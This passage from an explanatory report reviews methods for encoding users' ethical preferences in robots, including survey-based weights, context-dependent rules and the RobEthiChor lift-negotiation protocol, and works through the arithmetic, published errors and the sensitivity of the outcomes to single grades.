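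The researchers then replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. At the lift, however, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, because they can change which side has the higher total. With the original scores, the most and least favoured patients together have a higher total than the second and third (1.003 against 0.34), but with the evenly spaced numbers their total is lower (1.993 against 1.997). Such cases evidently made little difference in the simulated exchange, but a robot that compares several conditions on each side meets the same kind of trade-off all the time.

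A single set of scores also hides disagreement among the participants. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), used the same answers to estimate how weights vary across the population. Each time a patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The weights represent what a random member of the surveyed group might think, not the donor's own views. Freedman reports that, judged by the drawn weights, matched patients ranked higher on average than when the algorithm used a single set of scores. But the new algorithm optimises those same drawn weights, so some improvement on this measure was almost guaranteed.

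*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) dealt with disagreement by looking for a few moral types among 99 Dutch car commuters, who had each said whether they supported or opposed 16 transport schemes. Each scheme would raise or lower car tax by 300 euros a year, commuting time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by 5 a year. A *latent class model* estimates how many groups best explain the answers, how large each group is, and the weights its members give to each effect, without anyone sorting people beforehand.

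The chosen model divides commuters into three groups. About 65 per cent wanted improvements in everything and cared most about injuries. About 22 per cent cared most about time, and gave 20 minutes of daily commuting more than twice the weight of 100 serious injuries a year. For the remaining 14 per cent, only tax had a statistically clear effect. Choosing three groups was partly a judgement, since a standard statistical criterion favoured at least four.

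Martinho and colleagues then imagined an artificial decision-maker that is uncertain which group's morality is right. It scores each policy using each group's weights, then averages the scores in proportion to the groups' sizes. They compared it with a system that uses one set of weights for everybody, on 5,000 random pairs of policies. The two disagreed on 85 pairs, or 1.7 per cent. They take this as a sign that moral uncertainty matters. But the number is small because each group's score is a weighted sum, and an average of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the "uncertain" system also uses one set of weights, slightly different from the other's. The average would not preserve a minority's refusal to trade deaths for lower taxes. Martinho and colleagues do suggest that later research could explore strict priority and an aversion to such "taboo" trade-offs.

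The most recent of the three applications combines strict priority with a sum from the start. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) wanted a formula that driverless cars could use to choose between harmful outcomes. They gave 24 choices to each of 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students. The options differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of their life the victim had already lived, whether the car broke the law, and environmental damage.

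Their *ethical goal function* has two stages. If one option involves no more than minor injury and the other involves serious injury or death, the car picks the less harmful option. Otherwise it adds up weights for the six considerations, using one set when lives are at stake and another when they aren't. Participants' answers didn't test the first stage, because no question paired the two levels of harm. The researchers based that stage on their pilot study and on participants' unanimous answer that physical harm should always count.

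Within the two levels, the sums correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One reason for the modest figure is that participants disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. Another reason may be that the considerations can't simply be added. Several participants said that a victim's responsibility mattered less if the victim was a child, which is a failure of preferential independence. Gros and colleagues did not test for such combinations.

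Some of the published weights are also easy to misread. In the life-and-death model, severe injury has a positive weight (0.46) and death a negative one (−0.70), but this doesn't mean participants liked severe injuries. Every option in those questions involved one or the other, so the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between the two weights, about 1.15, is meaningful.

The paper also compares weights across its two models and concludes that responsibility matters more in grave cases. Harming somebody who bore no responsibility has a weight of −1.90 when lives are at stake and −0.72 when they aren't. Part of this difference could come from participants answering the grave questions more consistently. Comparing weights within each model avoids this problem. Harming a blameless person counted about as much as a severe breach of traffic law in the grave cases, and about three-quarters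 as much in the others. This comparison also suggests that responsibility matters more in grave cases, but the difference is much smaller.

### From a group's weights to Alice's

All three applications describe groups. If three-quarters of passengers always put the injured first and a quarter always put the elderly first, the pooled odds are 3 to 1, the same as Alice's. But no passenger in that group has odds of 3 to 1, so a robot that used those odds would misrepresent everybody. An airport could reasonably use group weights for a shared default, but a personal profile needs estimates for one person.

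Estimating these weights from Alice's answers alone would take too long. The app would need around 80 choices about one pair of conditions to estimate her odds for that pair to within a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. The practical solution is to start from other users' answers and adjust the estimate using hers. Statisticians do this with a *mixed logit* model. It estimates how weights vary across a population, much as Freedman's follow-up did, and then finds the most plausible weights for one person given her answers. Gros and colleagues recommend such models for future work.

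Suppose the difference in utility between an injury and old age averages 0.4 among earlier users, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Alice favoured the injured in 15 of 20 questions, and her answers alone suggest a difference of 1.1. Averaging the two figures, each weighted by its precision, gives about 0.9, or odds of 2.4 to 1. If she had answered only four questions and favoured the injured in three, the estimate would be about 0.6, or odds of less than 2 to 1. The fewer questions she answers, the closer her profile is to the average user's. This works well for a passenger in a hurry but badly for one with unusual views, so the app should show Alice the result and let her change it.

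Latent classes reduce the number of answers needed. From a handful, the program can estimate how likely Alice is to belong to each group and combine the groups' weights accordingly. But the result is always a mixture of the existing groups, so this method would fail a user who cares about something that none of them does.

### One user's 5 and another's

Alice and Bob may both give boarding emergencies a 5 without caring about them equally, because Bob may give fives freely while Alice reserves them for what she considers most important. Subtracting each user's average grade corrects for overall generosity, but not for differences in how widely users spread their grades.

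Better questions about priorities would not show how large Bob's weights are. If the program doubles all of them, his preferred choice in every pair stays the same, so his choices can't show which set is true. How often he wavers isn't independent evidence either, since the model can attribute it to weaker preferences or to lower consistency. Martinho and colleagues' average has this problem, because a group whose members answer consistently gets larger weights and therefore more influence than its size alone would justify.

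RobEthiChor mostly avoids the problem because each robot uses only its own user's grades, so neither has to compare an Alice point with a Bob point. The problem would return if the airport let the lift decide by adding the two users' utilities. If going first is worth 3 points to Alice and 2 to Bob, Alice gets the lift. If Bob's app had used numbers twice as large, he would get it by 4 to 3, although nothing about either passenger has changed.

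A designer can force the numbers onto a common scale by rescaling everyone's weights so that the highest is 1, which assumes that everyone's greatest concern matters equally. The designer can instead give each user 100 points to divide among the conditions. A user who cares about two conditions can then put 50 points on each, while a user who cares about ten has an average of 10 for each. No measurement shows that either method is correct, so the airport should defend its choice as a decision about how much say each person should have.

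Expressing weights in minutes helps with part of this. If an injury counts for ten minutes in Alice's profile and four in Bob's, the figures share a unit, so we can say that Alice gives injuries more weight relative to waiting than Bob does. But ten minutes of standing is harder on Alice's injured leg than on a healthy one, so the same number of minutes can still mean different hardship. Some negotiation rules, including Nash bargaining, give the same result whatever unit each side uses.

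## Making the profile depend on context

Even if Alice's grades are on a sound scale, they apply only to the circumstances she had in mind when she gave them. An injury may matter more to her in a hospital than at an airport, and less when the next lift is a minute away. Her robot needs a way to find the grades that fit each situation, including ones she never considered.

### One table for each place

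Memon and colleagues give Alice a separate set of grades for each context:

| Give precedence to | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| elderly people | 2 | 2 |
| injured people | 3 | 4 |
| people in an emergency | 5 | 5 |
| people travelling with a pet | 2 | not applicable |
| people with serious medical conditions | not applicable | 3 |

This is easy to program, and Alice can check every number. Formally, though, the grades belong to the whole context, and Alice's context at the airport includes gate 11, so a gate change would put her in a context she has never graded. In practice, presumably only the location selects the table, which means a designer has decided that gates make no moral difference.

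The number of tables grows quickly once other attributes matter. Suppose Alice's grades could depend on whether she is at an airport or a hospital, whether the place is crowded, whether the next lift is due soon, and whether it is day or night. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 tables. With 17 dispositions in each table, she would have to supply 272 grades. With ten places instead of two, the total would be 1,360, and each further yes-or-no attribute would double it.

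Most of those grades would repeat. Of the three dispositions Alice grades in both places, only the one about injured people gets a different grade. A program could store one basic grade for each disposition and add the exceptions, such as "injured people: 3, but 4 in a hospital". If each grade depended on only one of the four attributes, 34 numbers would replace the 272. But somebody would first have to find out which attribute matters to which disposition, and users may differ about that too.

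Alice has no table of grades for ferry terminals. If the program counts missing grades as zero, her robot will score every claim there at zero, including her own, and refuse every offer because it treats ties as refusals. The robot would never give way in a place she hadn't graded, however generous she is at airports. Using her grades from the most similar place would be better, but that requires a definition of similarity.

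### Recording a choice with its reasons

Donati and colleagues designed their 2026 model to carry preferences over to new situations. It takes a user's choices in everyday dilemmas and stores them in a form general enough to apply elsewhere, so the user doesn't have to give grades in each place. Their main worked example is the private garden with the unguarded fruit.

The designer first describes the *world setting*, a list of statements that are each true or false. The list for the garden has five: the garden is private property, nobody is watching, there is access control, the access control is not active, and there is something desirable inside.

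Next, the designer rates each available action from 1 to 5 on the four L'Aquila principles: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, social norms, and personal experience. Taking a fruit gets (1, 4, 1, 3) and leaving it gets (5, 2, 5, 4). These ratings can change with the setting. In a public garden, taking a fruit conflicts less with social norms, so its rating on that principle rises from 1 to 3.

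In the example, the user takes a fruit and justifies this with (1, 5, 1, 5), which means she based the choice on her own interests and experience.

The program checks whether her reasons resemble the designer's ratings for that action. It uses the Jaccard–Ruzicka index, which takes the smaller and the larger of the two ratings for each principle and divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

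similarity = Σ min(uᵢ, vᵢ) / Σ max(uᵢ, vᵢ).

For the garden, this is (1 + 4 + 1 + 3) / (1 + 5 + 1 + 5) = 9/12 = 0.75. The threshold in the example is 0.70, so the answer counts as consistent and the program stores a disposition:

garden setting, {(1, 4, 1, 3), (5, 2, 5, 4)} ↦ (1, 4, 1, 3).

The record means that when this user is in such a setting and can choose between these two kinds of action, she tends to choose the first. Because the record isn't specific to fruit, it can apply to other cases.

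The record doesn't contain her own ratings either. The program uses them to decide whether to accept her answer and then discards them, so two people who take the fruit for somewhat different reasons end up with identical records. A robot could use the record to choose an action, but RobEthiChor's acceptance rule could not include it in a sum because it has no grade.

### What the consistency test measures

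The test is meant to catch answers that make little sense, such as when a person helps the clerk at the post office but says that other people's needs hardly counted. Donati and colleagues (2024) left this judgement to an unspecified "oracle". A program can calculate the index, but the result for the post office example is odd.

Donati and colleagues describe a person who would help the clerk and who justifies this with the ratings (5, 2, 2, 5). They expect her to act similarly whenever one person can solve a problem that affects many. Elsewhere in the paper, they rate the action of helping the clerk (5, 2, 4, 1). They don't compare the two sets of ratings, but doing so gives 10/16, or 0.625. With the threshold from the garden example, the program would record nothing about a person they describe as a typical helper.

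Her answer would pass a lower threshold. The second problem is that the result depends on how the designer numbers the scale, and no threshold fixes that. The table shows what happens to both answers if the five ratings run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

| Case and scale | User's ratings | Designer's ratings | Similarity | Above 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden, 1 to 5 | (1, 5, 1, 5) | (1, 4, 1, 3) | 9/12 = 0.75 | yes |
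| Garden, 0 to 4 | (0, 4, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 5/8 = 0.625 | no |
| Post office, 1 to 5 | (5, 2, 2, 5) | (5, 2, 4, 1) | 10/16 = 0.625 | no |
| Post office, 0 to 4 | (4, 1, 1, 4) | (4, 1, 3, 0) | 6/12 = 0.50 | no |

Renumbering the scale reverses the verdict on the garden, even though neither the user nor the designer has changed their mind. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the total gap between the two sets of ratings to the sum of the larger rating in each pair. In the garden, the gap is 3 points on either scale, but the sum falls from 12 to 8, so the index falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

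The index therefore needs a ratio scale, but the 2024 paper describes the ratings as an interval scale. The index is also more lenient toward people who give high ratings. A gap of 3 points passes if the larger ratings add up to 12 but fails if they add up to 10.

Dividing the gap by the largest possible gap, 16 points, would solve both problems. The garden would score 0.81 and the post office 0.625, whichever numbering the designer uses. Donati and colleagues call the index a candidate and say that designers can adjust the test, so this change would fit their model. The new index would still treat all steps on the scale as equal, and someone would still have to justify the threshold with data from real users.

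Even a better measure would leave open whether the program should discard the post-office answer. Most of the gap arises because the user rates personal experience at 5 and the designer rates it at 1. People in the questionnaire trial tended to rate personal experience highly whatever they decided, so a designer who rates it at 1 will reject many ordinary answers. The user made a clear choice, and the only problem is that the designer didn't expect her reasons, so the program should keep her choice and ask about those reasons.

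### Carrying a choice over to a new case

When the user meets a new situation, the program needs the situation's world setting and a set of ratings for each available action. If exactly one stored disposition has the same setting and the same ratings, the program follows it. Otherwise, Donati and colleagues do not specify a method. The program could do nothing, pick at random, use the disposition with the closest setting, or use the one whose available actions have the most similar ratings.

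They illustrate transfer with a digital assistant that can swap its user's place in a queue with that of a person in a wheelchair. They rate swapping (4, 4, 4, 5) and not swapping (4, 4, 2, 2). The assistant swaps because of a disposition stored from a similar case, which they don't specify.

The program would learn almost nothing from the post office, even though somebody who helps the clerk might well help here. Helping the clerk, rated (5, 2, 4, 1), has a similarity of 11/18 = 0.61 with swapping and 9/15 = 0.60 with not swapping.

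One reason is that swapping and not swapping are both rated 4 for consequences for others. Both actions affect the person in the wheelchair, but only swapping helps him. In the garden, by contrast, leaving the fruit is rated 5 and taking it is rated 1, as if the rating measured benefit. The 2024 paper had already identified the "direction" of an action as something a program would need to know. The designer should rate how good or bad the consequences are, not just whether they matter.

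Settings are hard to compare because some differences matter more than others. Donati and colleagues suggest using the *Hamming distance*, the number of facts on which two settings differ. Suppose Alice has made her choices at her home airport. A ferry terminal differs on two listed facts, because it has no security screening and stands on the waterfront. Another airport differs only in having no ramp, so a passenger in a wheelchair who doesn't get the lift is stuck. By Hamming distance, the second airport is more similar to Alice's than the ferry terminal is, but the missing ramp is the only difference likely to change her answer.

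The designer could weight some facts more heavily than others, using questions like the variation with fallen fruit in the garden. If adding one fact often changes people's answers, that fact should count heavily. Donati and colleagues plan instead to have software learn the transfer method from each user's stored dispositions through *inductive logic programming*, which searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. But the existing questionnaire would supply at most thirteen examples per user, and many different rules would fit so few examples.

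### Writing the context into the preference

Designers can also write down the conditions a preference depends on, instead of relying on similarity. Suppose Alice lets an injured stranger take the lift first unless her own flight is boarding. If the stranger has a medical emergency, she gives way even then. Researchers have developed at least three ways to write such a preference.

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, lists what a person prefers under each combination of relevant facts, other things being equal. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, explain it with a diner who prefers red wine to white if the meal includes meat. Alice's preference depends on two facts, so it needs four entries, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

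| Alice's flight is boarding | Stranger has a medical emergency | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | give way ≻ claim the lift |
| no | yes | give way ≻ claim the lift |
| yes | no | claim the lift ≻ give way |
| yes | yes | give way ≻ claim the lift |

The CP-net leaves out facts that don't affect Alice's preferences, such as the gate number. But it needs an entry for every combination of the facts that do, so a preference that depends on five yes-or-no facts needs 32 entries. It also only ranks options, so it can't show how much more Alice cares about one passenger's claim than another's.

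Awad and colleagues point out that an ordinary CP-net has no separate place for context, because all its variables describe things a person has preferences about. Alice can't choose whether her flight is boarding, for example, and her preference about it is irrelevant. The researchers propose a version with three kinds of variable. *Scenario variables* describe the circumstances, *evaluation variables* record the person's estimates of the consequences, such as how much worse off the others in a queue would be, and *preference variables* cover the decision itself.

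They developed this from a study of queue-jumping, using answers from 301 people. Each person read about a deli, an airport security check or a bathroom, and judged whether various people could skip the line. One customer had dropped his soup spoon, and one traveller had a flight leaving in 20 minutes. Approval varied by degree across cases. A simple rule, such as letting anyone who doesn't want the main service skip the line, could not explain the pattern. Of the estimates participants made, the one most closely related to their verdicts was how things would turn out if everyone in the same situation skipped the line.

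For Alice's robot, this suggests comparing places by how waiting would affect people there. A ferry terminal resembles an airport if a passenger who misses the lift is as likely to miss a departure there as at an airport, even if the buildings differ in other ways.

Rules with exceptions are a shorter way to make a profile depend on context. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues introduced *SLEEC rules* for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that a robot should follow. Philosophers, lawyers and domain experts write the rules in ordinary language, check them against what the robot can do, and revise them until the rules no longer conflict. In the best-known example, a care robot opens the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

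Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this pattern into logic. They start with the word "unless". If Ana attends a meeting unless she is in Rome, then she attends whenever she is not in Rome. It doesn't follow that she stays away when she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. A rule for a robot therefore has to add what happens "in which case". Alice's preference becomes:

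IF an injured stranger wants the lift THEN give way, UNLESS my flight is boarding IN WHICH CASE claim the lift, UNLESS the stranger has a medical emergency IN WHICH CASE give way.

If I stands for an injured stranger who wants the lift, B for boarding and E for the emergency, the translation is

- I ∧ ¬B → give way;
- I ∧ B ∧ ¬E → claim the lift;
- I ∧ B ∧ E → give way.

Each new exception adds only one line, but their order matters. If Alice puts the medical emergency first and boarding second, her robot will give way when her flight is boarding and the stranger is merely injured, and will claim the lift when the stranger has a medical emergency. She wants the opposite in both cases. An app should therefore show her the robot's decisions in a few cases and ask her to confirm them.

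*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to earlier translations that treat "unless" as a plain "or", because this causes logical inconsistencies in rules with several exceptions. The three lines above avoid that problem because their conditions exclude one another, so only one response can apply.

Separate rules can still conflict. If Alice adds a rule that she should always go first when she is in pain, her robot may have to both claim the lift and give it up. Yaman and colleagues built a tool, SLEECVAL, that finds conflicting and redundant rules. Troquard and colleagues show that working out what a set of rules requires can be very slow in the worst case. This should rarely be a problem for a robot at a lift, because it can usually determine which of a few conditions hold and look up the matching line.

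Troquard and colleagues also show how a shared rule can draw on personal preferences. In their example, Ana, Bob and Luc hold numbers 3, 4 and 5 at a post office, and Luc is blind. The system normally calls people in order. Ana has agreed to give priority to blind people, and Luc has asked to receive it, so the system calls Luc on turn 3 and thanks Ana. If Luc had not asked, it would call Ana. Giving priority and asking for it are separate settings here, whereas RobEthiChor uses one grade for both. Bob keeps his turn as long as Ana takes Luc's number. The published program doesn't reassign that number, so a working system would need to add this step.

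A third approach switches between whole rankings. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, an agent that Louise Dennis and colleagues built for exceptional circumstances. A planning system proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it affects. Ethan then ranks the plans by the principles they violate, using a policy that depends on the context. Alice's two policies, from least to most serious violation, would be:

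- *ordinary trip:* Alice waits < an injured stranger waits < a medical emergency waits;
- *flight boarding:* an injured stranger waits < Alice misses her flight < a medical emergency waits.

Her flight is boarding, and an injured stranger also wants the lift. If the robot claims the lift, the stranger has to wait, and if it gives way, she misses her flight. Under the second policy, missing the flight is worse, so the robot claims the lift.

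Dennis and colleagues used *model checking*, which examines the states a program can reach, to verify that Ethan violated a principle only when every other available plan was worse. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) applies formal verification to several systems, including a smart-home reasoner. Such checks help a regulator confirm that a machine follows its policy, but they don't show whether Alice would accept that policy. The designer must also decide what happens when two contexts apply at once, for example when Alice is boarding with a child and has separate policies for boarding and for travelling with a child.

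Rules with exceptions look like the best of the three for Alice's profile. They are short, she can read them, and they can set grades as well as actions, as in "the grade for injured people is 3, unless Alice is in a hospital, in which case it is 4". RobEthiChor could use rules in that form without changing how it scores an offer. They don't help in places that Alice hasn't thought about, so she would still need provisional grades there.

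### When an extra option changes the choice

A person's choice can depend on which other options are available, including ones they don't choose. Donati and colleagues give the example of someone who picks the apple from an apple, a peach and a pear, but picks the peach when there is no pear. This *menu effect* violates a common assumption in decision theory, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which implies that removing an option a person didn't choose shouldn't change their choice.

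Their stored dispositions can represent this person because each one includes the set of available actions. But two of the methods they suggest for transfer would predict her choices incorrectly. One applies a choice from a small set to a larger set that contains all the same items, so it would predict the peach when all three fruits are available. The other applies a choice from a large set to a smaller one that still includes the chosen item, so it would predict the apple when the pear is missing.

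Moral views can cause menu effects. Suppose Carla thinks it selfish to take the earliest hospital appointment. She takes 9:30 when offered 9:00 or 9:30, but takes 9:00 when 8:30 is also available. Fixed scores for each time can't reproduce both choices, because the first requires 9:30 to score higher than 9:00 and the second requires the reverse. A designer can fix this by describing the options more fully. Carla's choices are consistent if "leaves the earliest appointment for someone else" has its own score.

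At the lift, Alice can only go first or wait, so menu effects are unlikely to matter much. In the hospital corridor, Memon and colleagues allow Bob either to wait for Alice or to take another route. Knowing that a detour exists may change how strongly Bob wants to go first, even if he would never take it. An app that asks about corridors should therefore ask both with and without a detour.

### Who decides which contexts are alike

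In all of these methods, the designer makes moral decisions before the user answers anything. Donati and colleagues ask whether a digital assistant should offer its user's earlier appointment to a tattooed man in a wheelchair. If the list of facts includes wheelchairs but not tattoos, the assistant will treat him like any other wheelchair user. Most people would approve of that, but the designer has decided it for the user. In the consistency test, the designer also decides which reasons for an action count as sensible.

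Donati and colleagues assume for simplicity that the ratings of actions are objective, but add that the people involved could use their own ratings. They leave the method of transfer to whoever sets up the system, whether a company or a user configuring her own assistant. Autili and colleagues want designers to specify how a system acquires and revises ethical preferences while it runs, instead of fixing them in advance. In their example of a drone that monitors wildlife, the acceptable level of disturbance may vary with the season and the mood of the local community.

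For the lift, the app should decide separately for each disposition whether to reuse Alice's airport grade at the ferry terminal, because two places can be alike in some respects but not others. A pilot group could grade all 17 dispositions for both airports and ferry terminals. Where nearly everyone gives a disposition the same grade in both places, the app can copy Alice's airport grade, and it can ask her about the rest.

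The app should mark copied grades as provisional and tell Alice when her robot has used one. If she says that a ferry terminal is nothing like an airport because the next boat leaves tomorrow, the app should add an exception to her profile for any place where the next departure is a day away. The exception would then also apply at a small airport with one flight a day.

The facts should not vary from user to user. Two robots at the same lift should agree on whether another lift is coming in a minute, even if only one of their users thinks it matters.

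## A negotiation rule built on graded dispositions

Once the context has selected a set of grades, Alice's robot needs a rule for responding to Bob's robot, and RobEthiChor provides one. Memon and colleagues know of no other system that negotiates from its users' own ethical profiles, so their rule is the best available test of whether robots can use graded dispositions to decide who takes the lift.

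The rule grew out of the 2023 parking design by Memon, Scoccia and colleagues, described earlier. Each offer in that design specified what the cars would do but did not describe the passengers. A 2024 poster, *A High-level Architecture of an Automated Context-aware Ethics-based Negotiation Approach*, added context and user status, and RobEthiChor then put status conditions into the offers.

### How a robot scores a claim

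The robots negotiate over a task, here taking the lift. To score a passenger's claim, a robot adds up its own user's grades for all the dispositions that the passenger's conditions activate. Memon and colleagues call the total the *ethical impact*:

I(S) = Σ ±g(d), for each disposition d that the conditions in S activate.

Here S is a set of conditions, and g(d) is the user's grade for disposition d in the current context. The sign is positive if the task serves the disposition and negative if it goes against it, although the worked examples use only positive signs. Each disposition counts only once, even if several conditions activate it, which prevents some of the double counting described earlier.

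When a robot receives an offer, it calculates

U = I(conditions the sender has disclosed) − I(all the receiver's own conditions)

and accepts if U is greater than zero. Both totals use the receiver's grades, and a tie counts as a refusal.

Such a sum needs a ratio scale, but the paper formally defines a profile only as an ordering of dispositions. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* keeps that definition.

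In the subtraction, Alice's robot counts every condition that is true of her, but only the conditions Bob's robot has disclosed so far. As long as no grade is negative, a new condition cannot lower Bob's score. The order of disclosure affects how soon Alice's robot would give way, but not whether it would do so once Bob's robot has disclosed everything.

### Taking turns and stopping

Bob's robot opens by disclosing one of Bob's conditions. If Alice's robot refuses, it replies with one of hers, and the two keep alternating, each adding one condition to those it has already disclosed. The aim is to disclose no more than necessary. Each robot starts with the condition its own user grades highest, because it has no access to the other user's grades and so can't predict which condition would persuade the other robot.

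A robot that has run out of conditions sends an *empty offer*, which lets the other side continue. If the last offer it received was also empty, it quits instead, and the negotiation ends without agreement. The exchange must end because both lists are finite and on each turn a robot either uses up one condition or sends an empty offer. A time limit on waiting for messages handles network failures.

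The robot that accepts an offer lets the other go first. It then waits, looks for another lift or plans a different route. The robot's ordinary controller can overrule the negotiation at any stage, for instance in an emergency.

The published pseudocode mishandles passengers who have no conditions to disclose, because it records the last offer received as empty before any offer has arrived. Suppose a healthy passenger with plenty of time meets Alice, and his robot starts. With nothing to disclose and the last offer received recorded as empty, his robot quits before receiving any information about her injured leg. The fallback rule may then give him the lift. If Alice's robot starts instead, his robot accepts her first offer as long as he grades injuries above zero. A programmer could fix this by using a separate marker for "nothing received yet". The tests would not have revealed the problem,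 because none of their negotiations was this short.

### The airport lift in numbers

In the paper's example, Alice's airport grades are 2 for elderly people, 3 for injured people and 5 for people in an emergency. Bob's robot first discloses his age. Alice's robot scores this at 2 and her injury at 3, so U = 2 − 3 = −1, and it refuses. It then discloses her injury, and Bob's robot refuses in turn. Bob's robot adds that his flight is about to board, which counts as an emergency. By Alice's grades, his age and emergency are worth 2 + 5 = 7, so U = 7 − 3 = 4, and her robot accepts.

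Memon and colleagues print the first calculation as 2 − 4 = −2, but they earlier valued Alice's claim at 3. They include "flight anxiety" among her conditions here, and a grade of 1 for it would explain the difference, but their table of grades has no such entry and their description of her status lists crowd anxiety instead. The journal version repeats the 4. The error doesn't change the outcome here, because Bob's age is worth less than either number and his full claim is worth more than both. It would matter if another passenger's conditions scored exactly 4, since Alice's robot would accept that claim if hers were worth 3 but refuse it if hers were worth 4.

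Readers can't check Bob's refusal because the example doesn't include his grades. The paper's total of 7 for his claim comes from Alice's grades.

The example also shows that the order of disclosure matters. Bob's boarding emergency alone would have scored 5 against Alice's 3, so if his robot had mentioned it first, he would have won without disclosing his age. In the story, his robot notices the gate change only after Alice's robot has refused his first offer. But the published procedure builds the full list of offers at the start, so it would need an extra step to handle information that arrives during the negotiation.

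### Two fuller passengers

For their tests, Memon and colleagues invented more detailed versions of Alice and Bob. Alice is a 29-year-old athlete who has a leg injury and has just learnt that she is pregnant. Bob is a 67-year-old retired teacher who has some health problems and whose first language isn't English. Their grades differ from those in the example, and so does one of the outcomes. Neither robot gives way at the airport, but Bob's robot gives way in the hospital.

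The paper reports these outcomes without the totals behind them, and the printed profiles don't show which condition activates which disposition. The totals below are this report's own and come from matching conditions to dispositions by name, for example by counting pre-natal care and age-related health issues as general medical needs. They agree with both reported outcomes.

| Disposition in the hospital | Who it applies to | Bob's grade | Alice's grade |
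|---|---|---|---|
| injured | both | 3 | 4 |
| general medical needs | both | 4 | 4 |
| emotional distress | both | 3 | 3 |
| pregnant | Alice | 3 | 3 |
| anxiety or crowd stress | Alice | 1 | 3 |
| elderly | Bob | 1 | 3 |
| non-native speaker | Bob | 2 | 2 |
| **Total for Alice** | | **14** | **17** |
| **Total for Bob** | | **13** | **16** |

Both profiles favour Alice by one point. Bob's grades give Alice's claim 14 points and his own 13, so his robot gives way. Alice's grades give her own claim 17 points and Bob's 16, so her robot would refuse him.

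Memon and colleagues attribute Alice's win to Bob's disposition to give precedence to people who are injured or have medical needs. That doesn't fit these figures, because Bob is injured and has medical needs too, so those dispositions add the same amount to both totals, as does emotional distress. Alice wins because, under Bob's dispositions, her pregnancy and crowd stress add 4 to her total, while his age and language add 3 to his. A robot that explains its decisions should leave out whatever the two passengers have in common, so it would be wrong for Bob's robot to tell him that he had to wait because Alice is injured.

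Alice's win also depends on how the designer sorts overlapping conditions. If pre-natal care activated only the disposition about pregnancy, it would add nothing to her claim, because her pregnancy already activates that disposition. Her claim would fall to 10 by Bob's grades, and his robot would refuse. But Bob's age-related health issues overlap with his age in much the same way. If the designer removed that overlap too, Bob's claim would fall to 9 and Alice would win again. A designer who merges overlapping conditions has to do so consistently, or one passenger will gain an advantage that neither user's morals support.

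Disclosing one condition at a time doesn't protect Alice's privacy here, because her robot has to disclose all five of her conditions to win. Any four are worth at most 13 by Bob's grades, which is only enough to tie.

At the airport, neither robot gives way, because each person's grades put their own claim higher. Alice is injured, pregnant, receiving pre-natal care and stressed by crowds, and her grades for these add up to 2 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 13. Bob is elderly, has health problems, is rushing to a flight and speaks English as a second language, which Alice grades at 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. By Bob's grades, his own claim is worth 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14 and Alice's is worth 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 9. In the earlier example, Alice gave way because she graded emergencies at 5. If she graded Bob's rush to his flight at 5 here, the two claims would tie at 13 and her robot would still refuse to give way.

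### How much depends on one grade

Bob's robot gives way in the hospital by a margin of one point, so changing one of his grades by one step can undo the agreement. This would happen if Bob graded pregnant people at 2 instead of 3, graded elderly people at 2 instead of 1, raised his grade for non-native speakers by one step, or lowered his grade for crowd stress by one step. In each case the totals would tie and Bob's robot would refuse. Alice's robot also refuses, so the fallback rule would decide.

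People's grades may well move by a step from one day to the next. The retested dilemmas described earlier suggested a typical error of about 0.7 of a grade. The typical error would be the same if each grade independently went up one step a quarter of the time, went down one step a quarter of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. In that case, the four grades that affect Bob's decision in the hospital would together reduce his margin to zero or below in 93 of 256 equally likely cases, so his robot would refuse Alice about 36 per cent of the time.

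The same four grades in Alice's profile decide whether her robot would let Bob go first. It normally wouldn't, but with this much noise it would about 14 per cent of the time. Combining the two gives the following results:

- both profiles favour Alice, as in the published result: 54 per cent;
- neither robot gives way: 31 per cent;
- both robots would give way: 9 per cent;
- both profiles favour Bob: 5 per cent.

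These figures illustrate the problem but don't predict what real users would do, because no real user has graded these dispositions twice. The hospital pair is an unusually close case. At the airport, Alice's robot falls short of accepting by 3 points and Bob's by 5, so no single one-step change would produce an agreement. The robots could treat close cases differently from clear ones. An app that ran this kind of calculation in advance could warn Bob which of his grades are likely to decide close encounters and ask him about those again.

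### When both passengers would give way

Each robot compares the same two claims using different grades, which gives four possible outcomes. If no grade is negative, they are as follows.

| | Alice's grades favour Alice, or tie | Alice's grades favour Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's grades favour Bob, or tie** | no agreement, so the fallback rule decides | Bob goes first |
| **Bob's grades favour Alice** | Alice goes first | the first robot to make a sufficient offer wins |

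In the bottom right-hand corner, Alice thinks Bob should go first and Bob thinks Alice should. Two people in that position at a doorway would each say "after you". RobEthiChor's robots can't make that offer, because a robot can only claim the lift or accept the other's claim once the other has made a good enough case.

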